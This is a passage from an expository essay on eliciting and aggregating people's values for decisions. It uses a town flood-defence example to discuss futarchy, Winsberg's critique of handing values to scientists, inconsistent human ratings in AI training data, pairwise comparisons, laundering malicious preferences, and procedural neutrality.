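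The council can use the same calculation to decide which facts are worth checking. Suppose the engineer thinks X's safety score might be 100 or 80 instead of 90. At 100, the threshold would fall to 50/90, or about 0.56, and the councillor with a weight of 0.6 would switch to X. At 80, the threshold would rise to about 0.71 and nobody would switch. So the council should pay for further tests only if they might raise X's score.

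People can easily misunderstand the weights, because what a weight means depends on the scale it applies to. Suppose the engineer decides that a score of 100 for saving money should represent twice as large a saving as before. The money scores halve to 10 and 35, and the threshold for X falls to about 0.45. The defences haven't changed, but a councillor who still says "0.6 for safety" now gets X instead of Y. To express the same values as before, she has to double the weight on money relative to safety. Her weight on safety then falls to about 0.43, and she gets Y again. The council therefore can't use the answers to a survey that asks how important safety is without saying how much safety and how much money are at stake.

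### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposed system of government, would replace the engineer with a betting market. Voters would elect representatives to define and update an official measure of welfare. Anyone could then bet on how a proposed policy would affect that measure, and the government would adopt the policy if market prices clearly implied that it would help. In the flood defence example, voters would supply the weight on safety and traders would supply the scores.

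The bets are conditional. Suppose a town has a welfare index, and a contract will pay $1 for each point on the index five years from now. People trade this contract in two markets, one on condition that the town builds a barrier and the other on condition that it doesn't. If the price is $74 in the first market and $70 in the second, traders as a group expect the barrier to add four points, so the town builds it. The organisers then cancel all trades in the second market and return the money. A trader who paid $74 in the first market because she expected the index to reach 80 keeps her contract and makes $6 if she is right.

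Traders lose money when they are wrong, so they have a reason to bet on what they expect rather than what they hope for. Someone who hates the barrier can try to block it by selling contracts cheaply in the first market, but other traders will profit from buying them, which pushes the price back up. This protection depends on having enough other traders, and a technical bill that affects one district might attract only a few. A rich trader also has more influence on prices than a poor one with equally good information.

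One objection is that people's values don't fit into a fixed measure. Whatever the measure leaves out doesn't count in the markets, so leaving out future generations or animals will favour policies that sacrifice them. Hanson accepts that a good measure would be hard to agree on, but thinks a country that put enough resources into the task could produce a reasonable one. Representatives could revise it as they noticed gaps. He also suggests letting a separate market veto policies that traders expect to do serious harm to welfare as people will define it in future. This veto would help with omissions that people later notice, but it wouldn't help a minority whose values are never included in the measure.

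In 2025 Optimism, an organisation that runs a blockchain network, tried a version of futarchy with play money. Forecasters predicted how much each project would add to the dollar value of the assets held on the network if it received a grant, and the projects with the highest forecasts received grants. That measure is easy to calculate, but it is a poor guide to what most people want from a network, because it rises with cryptocurrency prices even if nobody new is using the network.

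The other main objection is that a conditional price may not reflect the policy's effects. Suppose the river is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and only the council knows which, because it commissioned a confidential survey.

| River | Welfare index with barrier | Welfare index without barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 70 | 60 |
| Safe | 85 | 90 |

If traders expect the council to build the barrier only when the river is dangerous, the contract is worth $70 on condition that the town builds and $90 on condition that it doesn't. The first price is lower because a decision to build would indicate that the river is dangerous. The barrier adds 10 points when the river is dangerous, but comparing the two prices makes it look like a loss of 20 points.

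The problem is worst when officials consult the market but keep the final decision. Under full futarchy the prices determine the decision, so traders can't learn the council's secrets from it. Even then, news that affects both the prices and the town's prospects might arrive before the decision. Hanson's suggested remedies include letting people with inside information trade, and deciding a small share of cases at random. If a coin flip decided whether to build, the contract would be worth $77.50 with the barrier and $75 without it, and the $2.50 difference would be the barrier's true average effect. Contracts that pay out only in the randomly decided cases would therefore give the right answer. But the town would sometimes have to choose the option with the lower contract price, and voters may not accept that for something as expensive as a flood barrier.

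### Whether values can be handed to experts

Futarchy and the Denver study both rely on people being able to state their values in a form that others can use. Several philosophers of science have made the same assumption about scientific advice, and Winsberg discusses three of their proposals. Wendy Parker proposes that the users of research give scientists a brief, in which they might say whether they would rather risk a false alarm or a missed danger. S. Andrew Schroeder wants scientists to work from values collected from the public. Kevin Elliott, with Daniel McKaughan, proposes that scientists disclose the values behind their choices, so that readers who disagree can work back to the evidence and draw their own conclusions from it.

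Winsberg argues that all of these will fail, because nobody can package values and hand them over. He gives five reasons:

1. It isn't enough to know what people want. Scientists need to know how much they want it compared with everything else.
2. People needn't be aware of the values that their own choices reflect.
3. The values that matter cover every later consequence of a scientific claim, not only the obvious ones.
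4. Values affect every choice that scientists make in building a model, as well as the conclusions they announce.
5. People combine values with beliefs in ways that they can't fully observe in themselves.

His simplest example is a pedestrian who asks an expert whether she can cross the road before a truck arrives. She can tell him she would rather he erred on the side of safety, but that doesn't help him much because he needs to know how far to err. He can tell her which brand of speed detector he used, but she doesn't know how cautious that makes his advice.

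His main example is a computer model of alcohol prices in South Africa. Its developers estimated that a minimum price of 10 rand per standard drink would cut drinking by 4.4% and prevent 20,585 deaths over twenty years. They divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. With ten groups, the model could also have shown whether the policy moved money from the poorest tenth to the next poorest tenth. A modeller who thinks such a transfer would be terrible has a reason to use ten groups. One who cares far more about the lives saved may prefer five, because the extra detail could distract people from the policy's benefits. She might also think a transfer bad today but tolerable in thirty years, because she expects fewer people to be poor by then. No member of the public could anticipate all of this in a brief, and the number of groups is only one of many such choices in the model.

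This is persuasive about large models, but the demand for exact values is often too strict. Winsberg imagines an expert who values the pedestrian's life at 1,234 times the value of her getting across, while she values it at 1,269 times. He points out that she can't reconstruct the exact advice she would have got from someone with her own values. But with these numbers, the expert's advice would differ from that person's only if the chance of being hit were between 1 in 1,270 and 1 in 1,235. Outside that range the difference in values doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter whether a councillor's weight on safety is 0.3 or 0.6. Winsberg grants that a pedestrian who knew the expert's values were close to hers could probably trust his advice.

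Rough values may therefore be enough when a decision has a few options and a few clear aims, as in Denver, but they are much less likely to be enough for a model with hundreds of technical choices. The modellers could publish results for both five and ten groups, but they can't publish results for every combination of choices, so someone has to decide which combinations to try.

Winsberg is more hopeful about having members of the public help make the technical choices during the research, although he sees serious obstacles here too. The modellers would have to explain each choice to people who don't know the science, and the modellers' own values might influence those explanations. If the public then disagreed with the modellers, it isn't clear whose choice should prevail.

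### Preferences formed by the act of asking

On Winsberg's account, a person always has one definite set of values, which the right decision problem would reveal. Psychologists who study judgement have reason to doubt this. The political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times and found so little connection on several issues that many respondents seemed to have no opinion to report. Other researchers found that people may choose one option over another but rate the second higher when they judge the two separately. Paul Slovic concluded that when people are asked for a preference, they often construct one from whatever considerations come to mind.

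Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this happens when developers train AI systems on people's ratings. They looked at two datasets in which the same person had rated identical or very similar material more than once. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two requests that meant much the same thing, both asking for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

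Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which a rater had changed a score for exactly the same exchange by at least 15 points.

| What the researchers thought had happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The rater had no real preference and answered anyway | 25 |
| The rater formed a preference on the spot | 14 |
| The rater misread or misunderstood the task | 4 |
| The rater had a real preference that hadn't settled yet | 1 |

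These numbers describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't imply that most ratings are meaningless. When raters in the other collection judged differently worded requests with the same meaning, 71% of the pairs of scores differed by at most 15 points, and 17% differed by more than 30. The labels in the table are the researchers' interpretations. The researchers classed the greeting as a case of no preference because they couldn't see what anyone would have a preference about, but a rater might have found the reply pleasant at first and tiresome the third time.

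What developers should do next depends on whether a rater has no preference or is forming one on the spot. If she has no view about a greeting, asking her again only produces another arbitrary number. If she is torn over whether a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" is balanced or evasive, developers can learn from both of her scores (87 and 54, in one rater's case) and could ask her about balance and evasiveness separately. Repeating questions won't reveal every problem, though. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean comforting. Each is consistent, but averaging their scores combines answers to two different questions.

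A town council faces the same difficulty when it surveys residents about flood defences. A resident who has never thought about the riverside may give a number to be polite. If she would have given a different number after seeing a photograph of a flooded kitchen, the council has partly created the preference it claims to follow. It can detect this by asking the same people again with different wording, and it can get fewer empty answers by letting people say they don't know.

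### Comparisons that hide what people want

Many researchers ask people to choose between two options rather than give numerical ratings, which seems easier. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) show two ways such choices can mislead someone who wants to learn how a whole decision rule should work.

Some priorities apply to the rule as a whole. Suppose the town can protect only one street in each of two floods, and a resident wants a rich street and a poor one to be protected once each. The council asks her about each flood separately. Her answer for one flood depends on what happens in the other, but she has to choose, so she picks the poor street both times. A program that copied her answers would never protect the rich street. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind cannot be detected from choices about single cases, no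 matter how many such choices people are asked to make.

The other problem is that a person's priorities can conflict. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley will kill either a thousand strangers or the respondent's mother. A respondent who wants both to save as many people as possible and to protect her family may have no settled answer. If the researcher insists on one, the respondent might choose arbitrarily or fall back on a simple rule, and a program that treats her choice as decisive will learn the wrong thing. Someone who has to choose whether the trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag has no answer either, but only because he doesn't care.

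Flanigan and Si simulated letting people say that they are undecided. The learning program needed considerably fewer questions to work out their preferences, because an undecided answer shows that the considerations on each side are closely balanced. Real people, however, might also use the option to avoid thinking about a hard case. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities directly, then using those priorities to interpret their choices. That would have worked for the resident with the two streets, who could easily have said that she wanted protection to be shared.

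### What a procedure still decides

Even a council that knew everyone's values perfectly would have to make several choices before it could use them, including whose values to count. Hammond and Adelman took their three aims from policymakers, and people who lived where the police used their guns most often might have listed others. A council might ask voters, taxpayers, everyone who could be flooded, or some combination of these groups. Winsberg points out that the values most people hold can differ from the ethically best values, and that decision theory doesn't determine which to use.

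The council also has to decide how to turn many answers into one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 questions about life in Malaysia. Three participants judged three possible answers to each question and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers each had majority approval, so keeping only the most popular answer would have discarded another that most people accepted. Chua and colleagues illustrate this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

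Chua and colleagues think the results reflect the different cultural and historical perspectives of a diverse country. The 79% figure is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if each of them had accepted every answer at random with a 65% chance, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct perspectives. Whatever explains the figure, choosing a single winner discards answers that most people would have been content with. Someone therefore has to decide whether the purpose requires a single winner, as it does when a town can build only one barrier, but not when a system that answers questions about history can mention both dates.

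Whether people with different values disagree also depends on which options they are given. Councillors whose weights on safety ran from 0.3 to 0.6 all preferred flood defence Y to X. Suppose an engineer proposes a third defence, Z, which scores 80 for safety and 50 for saving money, for a total of 50 + 30w. The councillor with a weight of 0.3 still prefers Y, which gets 67 points to Z's 59. But the councillor with a weight of 0.6 now prefers Z, which gets 68 points to Y's 64. They disagree although neither has changed her values and nobody disputes the scores. Whoever decides which designs reach the council can therefore create or prevent a disagreement.

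### Leaving some preferences out

A procedure that adds up everybody's preferences will include some malicious ones. Suppose ten people dislike a neighbour so much that each would gain 3 units of utility from seeing his house flooded, while he would lose 20. Their total gain of 30 exceeds his loss, so a council that counts every preference equally should let the house flood.

John Harsanyi, who thought that morality should promote the satisfaction of people's informed preferences, wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that we care about satisfying other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this filtering "laundering" preferences, and observed that people often do it themselves. If a woman is ashamed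 of envying her neighbour and doesn't want the council to act on her envy, the council respects her by leaving it out.

Malicious preferences are harder to identify. The resident who hoped the barrier would lower house prices wanted something that would hurt the owners, but she wanted it for her children's sake. If there were another way to house them, she would be glad to see the owners keep their money. One possible test is whether someone would still want the outcome if it harmed nobody. By this test, the mother's preference is not malicious and the ten neighbours' preferences are. But the test also counts as malicious the wish that a polluter suffer for poisoning the river, which many people would call a wish for justice.

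When residents' preferences are ill-informed, a council can often share the hydrologist's forecast and ask again instead of excluding anyone. If it doesn't have time for that, it might replace residents' answers with a guess at what they would say if they knew more, but that gives a lot of power to whoever makes the guess.

Filtering out inconsistent raters can change the outcome, even though it seems purely technical. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters who were more consistent than average also judged requests to be more harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict in 18.6% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that inconsistency pushes verdicts in one direction. But a rater who gives 100 to everything is perfectly consistent and extremely strict, so selecting for consistency may partly select for strictness.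 The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering leads to better AI systems. A developer who adopts it will get more cautious ratings, and should decide whether it wants them.

### Whether a procedure can be neutral

Since people have to make these choices, critics say that no procedure is neutral between values, and that neutrality is itself a value which some people reject. Suppose a family have lived by the river for generations and think that no amount of money could make up for losing their home. The council asks them to fill in a form dividing 100 points between safety, cost and heritage. If they give all 100 to heritage, the council will conclude that they don't care whether anyone drowns. If they give heritage 60, the council will assume that a large enough saving could compensate them. The form suits people who think in trade-offs, but the family can't express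 their view on it.

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the standard reply, which distinguishes neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. Neutrality of effect is impossible because any set of rules will make some ways of life easier to pursue than others, but officials can still avoid choosing rules in order to favour one way of life. The council is neutral in aim if it uses the form because it is cheap to process, even though the family do badly, but not if it uses the form because it expects families like theirs to lose.

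The reply answers the charge of favouritism, but once the family have explained the problem, the council can no longer say that it didn't know. It could add a box for things that people refuse to trade, or let them explain their answers in writing. If it refuses both, it needs a reason that the family could recognise as fair, and saving a little paperwork probably isn't one.

The critics are still right that neutrality of aim is a value. A resident who believes that the river is sacred and that the council's first duty is to protect it will not accept that her view should count the same as her neighbours' views about parking. The council can reply that people with opposed beliefs have to share the town, and that each would object to a rule designed to favour somebody else's beliefs. This is a good argument, but it appeals to fairness, so it will convince her only if she already cares about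 being fair to people she thinks are wrong.
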